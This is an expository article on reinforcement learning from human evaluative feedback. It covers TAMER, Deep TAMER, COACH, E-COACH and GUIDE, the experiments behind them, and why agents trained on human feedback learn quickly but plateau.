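# Combining human evaluative feedback with task reward in reinforcement learning

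## Why agents trained by human feedback learn fast and then stop improving

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. This reward usually comes from the environment, such as points in a game or a penalty for every second a robot takes to reach its goal, and is called the task reward. A person watching the agent, called the trainer, can also give evaluative feedback by pressing one key when the agent does well and another when it does badly.

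An agent trained only on human evaluative feedback often behaves sensibly after a few attempts and then stops improving, while one trained only on task reward may perform poorly for hundreds of attempts and still end up performing better. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have looked for ways to use both signals in one agent. How well a combination works depends a good deal on why each signal falls short by itself.

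### Learning from task reward

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken), a distribution of starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

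G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much.

Many algorithms estimate Q-values. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and Q\*(s,a) is the expected return if the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards. An agent with accurate values of Q\* can solve the task by taking the action with the highest Q\* in each state.

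SARSA is one way to learn Q-values. Its name spells out the experience it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each step the agent adjusts its old estimate toward a better-informed one,

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Most of the experiments by Knox and Stone that follow use a variant, SARSA(λ), which passes each correction back to recently visited states and actions as well. Q-learning changes one term:

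Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

SARSA updates its value estimates using the action the agent will actually take next, while Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best. SARSA is therefore on-policy, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns the value of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one.

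The difference can change which action an agent prefers. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives an example in which moving up from a certain state is the best choice but takes the agent close to a place where a random move brings a large penalty. Q-learning estimates the value of moving up at 23.28 and moving right at 19.48, however much the agent explores. When 20% of the agent's moves are random, SARSA's estimates are 7.9 for up and 9.27 for right, so the agent goes right. When 10% are random, SARSA gives moving up the higher value. This difference also matters for several combined methods, in which the trainer's feedback determines some of the agent's actions.

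Both algorithms start slowly because of the credit assignment problem, which Knox and Stone (2010) illustrate with chess in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. A typical reward function returns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A blunder on move twelve therefore earns the same reward as a brilliant move, and the agent has to play many games before information about the result reaches its estimates for move twelve.

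### Learning from the trainer: TAMER

A person watching an agent play a game can judge its actions before the game ends. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) builds a learning framework on this observation. It removes the task reward from the MDP, so an action counts as correct only if the trainer approves of it. The agent learns a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s.

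At every time step, the agent converts the trainer's key presses since the previous step into a number h, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. If h is zero, the agent changes nothing, since a silent trainer may have looked away or finished training.

If h is not zero, the agent has to work out which action the trainer meant. This is easy in a slow task, because the trainer has time to judge each action before the next one. In a fast task, several actions may go by before the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore spread the credit over recent time steps. They assume a probability distribution over the trainer's delay and give each step a share of credit equal to the probability that it was the target. For one fast task with actions about 0.15 seconds apart, they assumed the delay was equally likely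 to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes exactly at the end of a time step, the step just finished gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Then comes ordinary regression. The simplest version describes each state and action by a list of numerical features f(s,a) and predicts feedback as a weighted sum, Ĥ(s,a) = w·f(s,a). The agent averages the features of the recent steps according to their credit, which gives a vector f̄, and moves the weights so as to shrink the prediction error:

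w ← w + α(h − w·f̄)f̄.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its current state, a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s,a). The framework does not require a linear model, and *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended it to high-dimensional state spaces.

A TAMER agent chooses the action that it expects to earn the most immediate feedback, which amounts to setting γ to zero. This would be a mistake with task reward, but two premises justify it for human feedback. The first is that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces immediately but that the trainer punishes because it will lead to trouble. If this premise holds, feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward. They offered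 it as a conjecture to guide design and had not tested it directly. The second premise is that feedback is delayed only by the moment it takes to judge an action and press a key. Together, the premises turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one, in which each piece of feedback is a label on a recent action.

The model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would; the sizes of its predictions need not be accurate. If the trainer's true inclination is +2 for one action and +1 for another, a model that predicts 0.3 and 0.1 produces the same behaviour. This is one reason an agent can learn a lot from so few key presses. Exploration is also easy. When the agent does something bad, the trainer punishes it until the predicted feedback for that action drops below that of another, and the agent tries the other action instead. Knox and Stone acknowledge that greedy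 choice may never find a good action if the trainer is unaware of it or does not know its worth.

### The Mountain Car and Tetris experiments

The 2009 experiments tested these ideas against agents that learned from task reward. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car sits in a valley between two hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the task reward is −1 per time step, so a higher score means the car reached the top sooner.

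Nineteen people each trained three agents, with twenty episodes per agent. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and reported results for the other two. The trainers knew that the goal was a high task reward per episode but knew nothing about the learning algorithm. Four of them had no background in computer science, and they did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. For comparison, Knox and Stone ran two SARSA(λ) agents with the same kind of function approximator, one with parameters tuned for the best total reward after 3 episodes and the other for the best total after 20.

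On average, the TAMER agents outperformed the first SARSA(λ) agent throughout. They outperformed the second for the first five episodes, after which it did about as well as they did. Over the twenty episodes, the TAMER agents collected more total reward than either SARSA(λ) agent. Their performance varied widely between trainers, however. Agents trained by the five best trainers outperformed both SARSA(λ) agents throughout, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the second SARSA(λ) agent.

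In Mountain Car, the average curves for TAMER and SARSA(λ) meet at around the fifth episode and do not clearly cross within twenty episodes. The comparison also favored the SARSA(λ) agents, because their twenty episodes don't include the at least fifty rounds of search used to tune their parameters.

Tetris shows a much larger gap, in both directions. The agent chooses where each falling piece lands, less than once per second, so that trainers can judge single placements. Nine people took part, four of them without a computer science background. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

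| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods had learned nothing by game 500 and game 100 respectively, but eventually cleared several thousand times as many lines as the TAMER agents ever did. They overtook the TAMER agents after hundreds or thousands of games, far more than any human trainer would sit through.

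The trainers don't explain all of that gap. The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are policy-search methods, which play many games with fixed parameters before changing them. SARSA(λ) is closer to TAMER because it updates after every step, and in Knox and Stone's attempts it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. TAMER learned Tetris faster than SARSA(λ) and stayed ahead throughout. In 2008, Knox and Stone suggested that TAMER's low peak probably came from making small incremental updates with a constant step size. They also thought the linear model might be able to represent an excellent policy but not a trainer's judgements.

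### Where the plateau comes from

Even an agent that learned the trainer's feedback perfectly would be limited by the trainer's mistakes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent in state s can reach the goal in ten steps by going left or in six by going right. With a task reward of −1 per step and no discounting, Q\*(s,left) = −10 and Q\*(s,right) = −6. But the trainer thinks left looks more promising, and gives it +0.8 on average against +0.5 for right. A TAMER agent learns these two numbers after a few key presses, goes left, and takes four extra steps every time it passes through s. More feedback of the same kind only makes Ĥ match the trainer's mistaken ranking more closely.

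Suppose a SARSA agent has settled on left, with an accurate estimate of −10, and still has a poor initial estimate of −20 for right. It picks a random action 10% of the time, so it tries right on about one visit in twenty, and it already values the states after that move correctly. With a step size of 0.1, each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward −6. The twelfth try lifts it above −10, so the agent switches to the better action after roughly 240 visits. This is much slower than a few key presses from a trainer, but the agent does correct its estimate, because it learns something about the value of right each time it tries it. A TAMER agent could make the same move and learn nothing from it unless the trainer noticed.

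A TAMER agent stops short of the best policy when argmaxₐ Ĥ(s,a) differs from argmaxₐ Q\*(s,a) in some state it visits. Errors in Ĥ matter only if they change the top-ranked action. Each visit to such a state then reduces expected return by the difference between the Q\* values of the best action and the chosen one, which may be negligible or severe depending on the state.

Such an error can arise in two ways. Ĥ may predict the trainer's judgement poorly because there was too little feedback, feedback was credited to the wrong actions, or the model is too simple; better learning can fix this. The trainer's judgement may also be wrong, in which case the error can be fixed only if the trainer changes his or her mind.

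Knox and Stone note that people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and colleagues observed informally that a trainer rarely has one exact policy in mind. Instead, the trainer will accept any of a set of policies as good enough, and this set may grow if the trainer gets bored or shrink if the agent does better than expected. Once the agent's policy is in the set, the trainer has little reason to correct it.

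The Tetris sessions fit this account. Feedback per game rose with the length of the games until the third game and then fell sharply, even though later games lasted about as long. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and said they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Since a TAMER agent changes nothing when the feedback is zero, most of the agents had a fixed policy from the sixth game on. It is hard to say whether the trainers were satisfied or had run into the limits of the linear model, and Knox and Stone did not run an experiment that could separate the two.

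In 2010, Knox and Stone described human feedback as rich yet flawed and MDP reward as poor yet "flawless". Feedback is rich because a single key press carries a judgement of an action's long-term worth. MDP reward is poor because most of it, as in chess, does not separate good actions from bad ones. It is flawless only by definition, because the reward and transition functions together determine which policies are optimal within the MDP. Whether the person who wrote the reward function specified the right goal is disputed.

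If this description is right, human feedback and task reward have complementary weaknesses. Knox and Stone therefore proposed in 2009 that an agent should rely on human feedback early and use task reward for later fine-tuning. They called the resulting family of methods TAMER+RL and began testing it the following year.

### Two measures of success

A combined method is only worth using if it improves on both the agent that learns from task reward alone and the agent that follows the feedback model alone. It can improve on them in final performance or in cumulative performance. Final performance is the task reward per episode at the end of a run, used as a proxy for the level the agent would reach with unlimited training. Cumulative performance is the task reward averaged over the whole run, so it also reflects how quickly the agent learns.

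Two agents can easily rank differently on final and cumulative performance. In a hypothetical run of 500 episodes of Mountain Car, one agent scores −130 per episode for the first 100 episodes and −95 from then on, while another scores −100 throughout. The first has the better final performance, −95 to −100, but the second has the better average over the whole run, −100 to −102. A task-reward learner roughly resembles the first agent and a trained TAMER agent the second, which is why a method can succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

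In their 2010 paper, Knox and Stone counted a method as successful if it did better than both parents on either measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) counted a method as fully successful only if it beat both parents on both measures.

Cumulative score and final performance are both imperfect measures. In the first TAMER+RL experiments, the trainer had finished before the run began, so the cumulative score leaves out the training episodes, which favors both the TAMER agent and the combined agent. Final performance is imperfect because learning may not be finished when a run ends. When Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) in Mountain Car for 1,000 episodes instead of 500, two versions with different parameters and initial Q-values averaged −98.8 and −102.8 over the last hundred. Since the same algorithm can reach different final levels even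 after twice the usual training, a small difference in final performance is weak evidence of how well a method could eventually perform.

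## The view that human feedback is enough if it is read correctly

The case for doing without task reward is that the plateau comes mostly from errors in the feedback model, not from the trainer's mistakes. The linear model in the Tetris experiments may have been too simple. TAMER also treats every key press as a fixed score for an action, which may not be what trainers mean. If better algorithms fixed both problems, an agent could keep improving as long as its trainer could see room for improvement. It might become much better at the task than its trainer, since people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves.

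Another practical argument for this view is that a trainer with two buttons can teach a behavior that nobody has written a reward function for. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point out that rewards do not naturally come from the environment, so somebody has to program them.

### A better model of the trainer: Deep TAMER

Deep TAMER replaces the linear model and its hand-chosen features with a deep neural network that takes images as input. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where each state was the two most recent screens, each 160 by 160 pixels. Each state therefore had 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback given by key presses.

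Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network before the trainer arrived. They used an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image and another tries to reconstruct the original from the compressed version. They trained it on screens from random play, then kept the compressing half, the encoder, fixed. The encoder turns each state into 100 numbers. Only a small network on top of it learns from the trainer. This network has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

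For each pairing of a key press h with a recent state and action, the network tries to reduce the loss

w[Ĥ(s,a) − h]²,

where the importance weight w is the probability that the trainer meant that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At about 20 steps per second, one key press then applies to some 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. The original TAMER fits a weighted sum of its predictions over the whole window to h, whereas Deep TAMER fits each prediction to h separately.

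The agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues replaced the long window with a distribution concentrated on shorter delays. This was probably because the trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, which usually took two to four seconds from the throw.

The last change is a feedback replay buffer, which stores every key press along with the steps it might refer to. The original TAMER learns from each piece of feedback once. Deep TAMER updates its network as soon as feedback arrives, and also every ten steps using old feedback from the buffer. Since trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, most of the updates came from the buffer.

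Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training an agent for ten minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and passed a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them.

None of the comparison methods came close to Deep TAMER in the same 15 minutes. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the game score, also learned nothing useful. Published agents of this kind had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for Bowling, which learned from human demonstrations.

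This is good evidence that a linear model was limiting TAMER's performance on images. It does not show which of the changes caused the improvement, because the encoder, the loss and the replay buffer all changed together. The 15 minutes also exclude the time spent training the encoder, although that training does not need a human.

### Praise for improvement: COACH

A better network does not help if the agent misinterprets the feedback. TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state depends little on what the agent usually does there. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as the agent improves, but this may only be because they get tired.

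MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, for harsh punishment, and +50, for generous praise. The dog did not learn from this feedback. In the third and last episode, it always took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. In the first two episodes, it behaved badly, in the same mediocre way, or well, depending on the experimental condition.

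| Behavior in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on first step of the last episode | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog is improving) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Tiredness can't explain this, since everyone had watched the same number of episodes.

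MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the agent's current policy picks each action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst one, V(s) is close to 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent nearly always picks the best one, V(s) is close to 10 and the same middle action has an advantage of about −5. A trainer who praises the middle action early on and punishes it later is therefore being consistent. Praise for the best action also shrinks toward zero as the agent picks it more often, which would explain why trainers give less feedback over time.

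The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When a dog repeats its usual step, that step has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. The formula also implies harsher feedback for a dog that is getting worse than for one that stays the same, but the experiment found no significant difference. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

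Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback directly into a policy-gradient update. Policy-gradient methods do not choose the action with the highest estimated value. They adjust the parameters θ of a policy π(s,a), which gives the probability of each action, in the direction that raises expected return. An actor-critic method does this with two parts: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place. After each action the update is

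θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a),

where f is the feedback and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the fact that common actions get more updates. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the update follows the gradient of expected return and leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Deep COACH, a later extension, uses a deep neural network for the policy.

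When it runs in real time, COACH applies feedback to the action taken a fixed time earlier and spreads it over the actions before that with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades at a chosen rate. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. Using COACH, one co-author taught it five behaviors, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviors, such as following a ball, but neither of the two that had to be built from parts.

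One demonstration shows why TAMER struggled. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the model's prediction for staying, so the model lowered that prediction until it was below the prediction for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

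The robot sessions had only one expert trainer, so MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the update rules in a simulated grid world, with 99 runs for each combination of update rule and feedback type. When the simulated trainer gave advantages as feedback, COACH did best. The median TAMER run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of TAMER runs failed in all 100 episodes. When the trainer instead gave mostly fixed feedback for correct actions, both methods worked and TAMER was slightly ahead. COACH's benefit thus depends on trainers grading against the agent's current behavior.

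### How far ahead the agent should look

An agent could also treat feedback as an ordinary reward and plan to collect as much of it as possible. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that all the earlier projects they examined discounted human feedback in a way that was short-sighted by the standards of reinforcement learning. Discount factors for task reward are rarely below 0.9, but for human feedback researchers had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away counted for about 13% as much as immediate feedback.

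Knox and Stone attribute this pattern to trainers' generosity. In their earlier Tetris and Mountain Car data, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game gave mostly praise.

This is harmless if the agent only compares the actions in front of it, but it becomes a problem once the agent adds feedback up over time. Take a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal 19 steps away. Say the trainer gives +1 for every step along the right path, and an average of +0.5 per step while the agent wanders in a circle:

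| Discount factor | Value of the direct path | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent maximizes its return by never reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

They first checked for it by using the feedback models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers from 2009 as reward functions for a SARSA(λ) agent. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the trainers had given their feedback to TAMER agents and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted agent.

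In a second experiment, people trained agents that were already using the discount factor being tested. The task was a grid world with 30 cells and a shortest path of 19 steps. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns Ĥ as TAMER does and then uses value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state. It went through all the states about 40 times per step, so that bad behavior would come from the objective rather than slow learning. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the feedback model contained at least one loop with a positive total.

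Making the task continuous solved most of the problem. In this version, the agent returned to the start immediately after reaching the goal and could keep earning praise. Performance was similar for all discount factors below 1. Among these, γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route to the goal. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 could find the goal from each of ten cells off the best path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 for γ = 0.9 and none for lower values. The far-sighted agents may have done better partly because they had more experience of the other cells during training. Still, this is probably the most promising result for anyone who wants to avoid task reward, because an agent that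 has learned where the goal is could in principle find a better route than its trainer had in mind.

This approach has been hard to extend to larger tasks. VI-TAMER needs to know where every action leads and must update every state many times per step. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone tried a version that mostly updates states near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. The median number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise makes familiar states look better than unvisited ones, whose values are still zero, so the agent stays where it is. Starting with high values for unvisited states would encourage it to explore, but it would then spend much of the session ignoring the trainer.

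### The 2021 convergence analysis

An agent usually cannot know in advance what kind of feedback its trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore asked which algorithms work with several kinds. Under reward feedback, the trainer gives the immediate task reward for each step. Under policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches a target policy and 0 if it does not. Under advantage feedback, the trainer gives the advantage A(s,a) for the agent's current policy.

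| Feedback | TAMER | COACH | E-COACH | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Converges, but possibly to a poor policy | Converges | Converges to the best policy |
| Policy | Works with enough exploration | Converges, but possibly to a poor policy | Converges | Converges to the target policy |
| Advantage | No proof; had difficulty in a test | Should converge | Converges | No proof; worked in a test |

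COACH's weakness is that its update leaves out the discount factor, γ. In an example from Shah and colleagues, going left is worth about 4 immediately and 14 in total, while going right is worth about 10 immediately. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not let the eligibility trace fade. As a result, each action gets credit for the discounted sum of all the feedback that follows it. With reward feedback, this sum estimates the Q-value, which is what a policy-gradient method needs. With advantage feedback, the later terms average to zero, because the agent's actions are on average neither better nor worse than its usual behavior, so only the advantage of the action itself remains. In both cases E-COACH follows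 the gradient of expected return, but the proof guarantees only that it ends at a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that is not a peak.

The argument for policy feedback is weaker. It assumes that E-COACH gets close to the policy that collects the most feedback, and that feedback of 1 is available at every step forever. If the task and the feedback both end at the goal, an agent can collect more feedback by circling than by reaching the goal, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this happen to Q-learning in their grid world when the simulated trainer rewarded correct actions. The problem does not arise in every task with a goal, since E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three kinds of feedback in Shah and colleagues' test, a 10-by-10 grid with ten runs per method.

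TAMER's failure under reward feedback may matter little in practice, because Shah and colleagues cite behavioral evidence that people don't usually give this kind of feedback. A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume a trainer who makes no mistakes. To give correct advantages, a person would have to know both the agent's policy and the long-term value of each action. Under policy feedback, an algorithm can at best reproduce the trainer's target policy, even if that policy is poor.

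### Whether beating the trainer removes the plateau

The Bowling agents that outscored their trainers show that a trainer's skill at playing does not limit the agent's. But the plateau is measured against what an agent could achieve with task reward, and agents that learned Bowling from task reward were unusually weak at the time. Tetris would be a harder test, since methods that used only the game's score eventually did far better there than TAMER. Warnell and colleagues tried only Bowling and stopped after 15 minutes, too early to tell where the agents would have levelled off.

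Bowling is also unusually easy to judge. A person who cannot bowl well can still count fallen pins, and the trainers seem to have waited to count them before pressing a key. Their feedback was therefore at least partly a report of the score, which was known within seconds of the throw. In chess or Tetris, the consequences of a move may take much longer to appear, so the trainer has to predict them.

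If the prediction is wrong, neither a deeper network nor a better reading of the feedback will correct it. With the trainer who prefers a ten-step route to the goal over a six-step one, Deep TAMER would learn this preference more accurately, and COACH would shift the agent toward the longer route whenever the trainer praised it as an improvement. A far-sighted agent could find the shorter route if the trainer praised it only for reaching the goal. But the trainer would then be delivering a simple task reward by hand, and the agent would again have to work out which of its earlier moves had been good.

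## The view that human feedback should be added to the task reward

A trainer who praises an agent only for reaching its goal is doing a job that the environment can often do by itself. When a task already has a reward function, the simplest way to use both signals is to add them and let the agent maximize the sum:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β·h.

Here h is the trainer's feedback, and the weight β sets how much it counts. A Q-learning agent needs only one extra term in its update:

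Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + βh + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish two versions. In one, h is the raw signal, so the agent receives the extra reward only when the trainer gives feedback. In the other, h is the prediction Ĥ(s,a) of a feedback model like TAMER's, which provides a value at every step, even after the trainer has left.

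In both versions, the agent treats approval as additional reward to accumulate. With γ = 0.99, approval expected ten steps from now adds about 0.9β to the value of the current action. TAMER treats the same key press only as a judgement of one recent action.

### Why adding is attractive

Adding human feedback to the task reward works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, because nearly all of them take a single number as the reward and make few assumptions about it. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for adding the feedback. Designers can later switch to a better algorithm without changing how they add the feedback.

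Feedback also helps when task rewards are sparse. Suppose a goal lies 20 steps down a corridor and reaching it gives the only reward in the task. An agent that uses the Q-learning update above, with all its estimates at zero, must first find the goal by luck. The first success changes only the value of the last step, the second can change the value of the step before it, and so on, so the agent has to reach the goal at least 20 times before its first step has a higher estimated value than the alternatives. If a trainer approves of that first step, its value rises the first time the agent takes it.

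The task reward can also correct for a trainer's mistakes. For example, a trainer might give +0.8 for starting a ten-step route and +0.5 for starting a six-step one, when the task reward is −1 per step. With β = 1 and no discounting, the totals are −9.2 and −5.5, so the agent learns to take the shorter route. It would learn to take the longer one only if β were above about 13.

In 2010, Knox and Stone expected human feedback to help a task-reward learner most when the agent must explore for a long time before it receives any informative reward, when it can easily get stuck on a mediocre solution, or when the reward is noisy. Most later work on adding human feedback to task reward has focused on sparse rewards.

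### Early agents

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, worked with a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning with a table of values, and its reward at each step was the sum of the environment's reward and the trainer's.

In Thomaz and Breazeal's first user study, people used the reward signal to comment on what the robot had just done, but also to encourage what they wanted it to do next. This is a problem for the formula because the update always credits h to a past action. If a trainer gives a reward because the robot is facing the right object and should now pick it up, the robot learns that its previous action was good. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that it could take guidance about future actions. In a second study it learned significantly better on several measures, which is evidence for the guidance more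 than for adding human feedback to the task reward.

Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) added spoken feedback to the task reward in the same way. Najar and Chetouani classify the system as also taking instructions, which influenced the agent's choice of action directly rather than through the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) added feedback from a simulated trainer to the task reward. A simulated robot had to move its right elbow in time with its left. The task reward was 1 when the two angles nearly matched and otherwise a penalty proportional to the error. Mathewson and Pilarski varied how often the trainer gave feedback, how often the feedback was correct, and how it faded over the following steps. Without feedback, the average error in the second half of a run was 0.22 radians. With feedback,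 it ranged from 0.12 with the best combination of settings to 0.38 with the worst.

These figures are hard to interpret. Feedback was correct only 60% of the time in the best combination and 90% of the time in the worst. The worst result comes from four runs with a standard error of 0.18, so it may not differ from the result without feedback. The best comes from seven runs, and Mathewson and Pilarski picked it after trying many combinations, which makes a lucky result more likely.

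### GUIDE: ten minutes of continuous feedback

GUIDE, by Zhang and colleagues, is a much larger test with real trainers. It replaces the two buttons with an on-screen scale. The trainer moves the mouse pointer up or down the scale to show how well the agent is doing, and the system reads a value at every step. Zhang and colleagues argue that this takes less attention than clicking and captures finer differences in judgement than two buttons can.

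Continuous feedback also makes it easier to decide which action the trainer meant. Deep TAMER spreads each key press over a window of recent steps. GUIDE assumes a constant delay and shifts all feedback earlier, by two seconds in one task and one second in the other two. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays after trying the system themselves.

At each step, the agent's reward is the unweighted sum of the human value and the environment's reward, so β is effectively 1. The agent learns with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for actions that vary continuously, such as a direction or a distance. The discount factor is 0.99.

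While the trainer gives feedback, a neural network learns to predict it from the state and action. Zhang and colleagues call this network a simulator of the trainer, and it plays the same role as Ĥ(s,a). They hold back one trajectory in five to check its predictions and stop training it when they no longer improve. The trainer leaves after ten minutes, and the agent trains for another ten with the simulator supplying the human part of the reward.

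Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithm or the tasks took part. In all three tasks, the agent received images:

- **Bowling** is a modified version of the Atari game, with ten rolls per game. The reward for each roll is the number of pins that fall.
- In **Find Treasure**, the agent searches a maze that it can see only in part. It gets +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.
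- **Hide-and-Seek** has the same rewards, but the agent has to catch a scripted opponent that runs away.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two standard algorithms that learned from the task reward alone, DDPG and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and with a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions. For the two maze tasks, they also gave an agent a dense reward written by experts. It rewarded the agent for exploring while the target was out of sight and for being close to it once it came into view.

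| Compared with | Bowling | Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | GUIDE slightly ahead | GUIDE's success rate up to 30% higher |
| SAC | About the same | GUIDE ahead |
| Continuous Deep TAMER | About the same | GUIDE's success rate up to 50% higher |
| Hand-made dense reward | Not tested | GUIDE behind |

The 30% and 50% are the largest gaps, not averages, and seem to come from the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE outperformed continuous Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points and DDPG by what Zhang and colleagues call a large margin. In the maze tasks, GUIDE matched the performance of the task-reward learners in half the training time.

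No run lasted longer than 20 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that DDPG or SAC had stopped improving by then. The study therefore shows that human feedback speeds up learning, but not whether it changes an agent's final performance. One measurement suggests that at least part of the advantage is temporary. In Find Treasure, GUIDE agents learned to explore the maze faster than DDPG agents during the first ten minutes, but later both explored at a similar rate.

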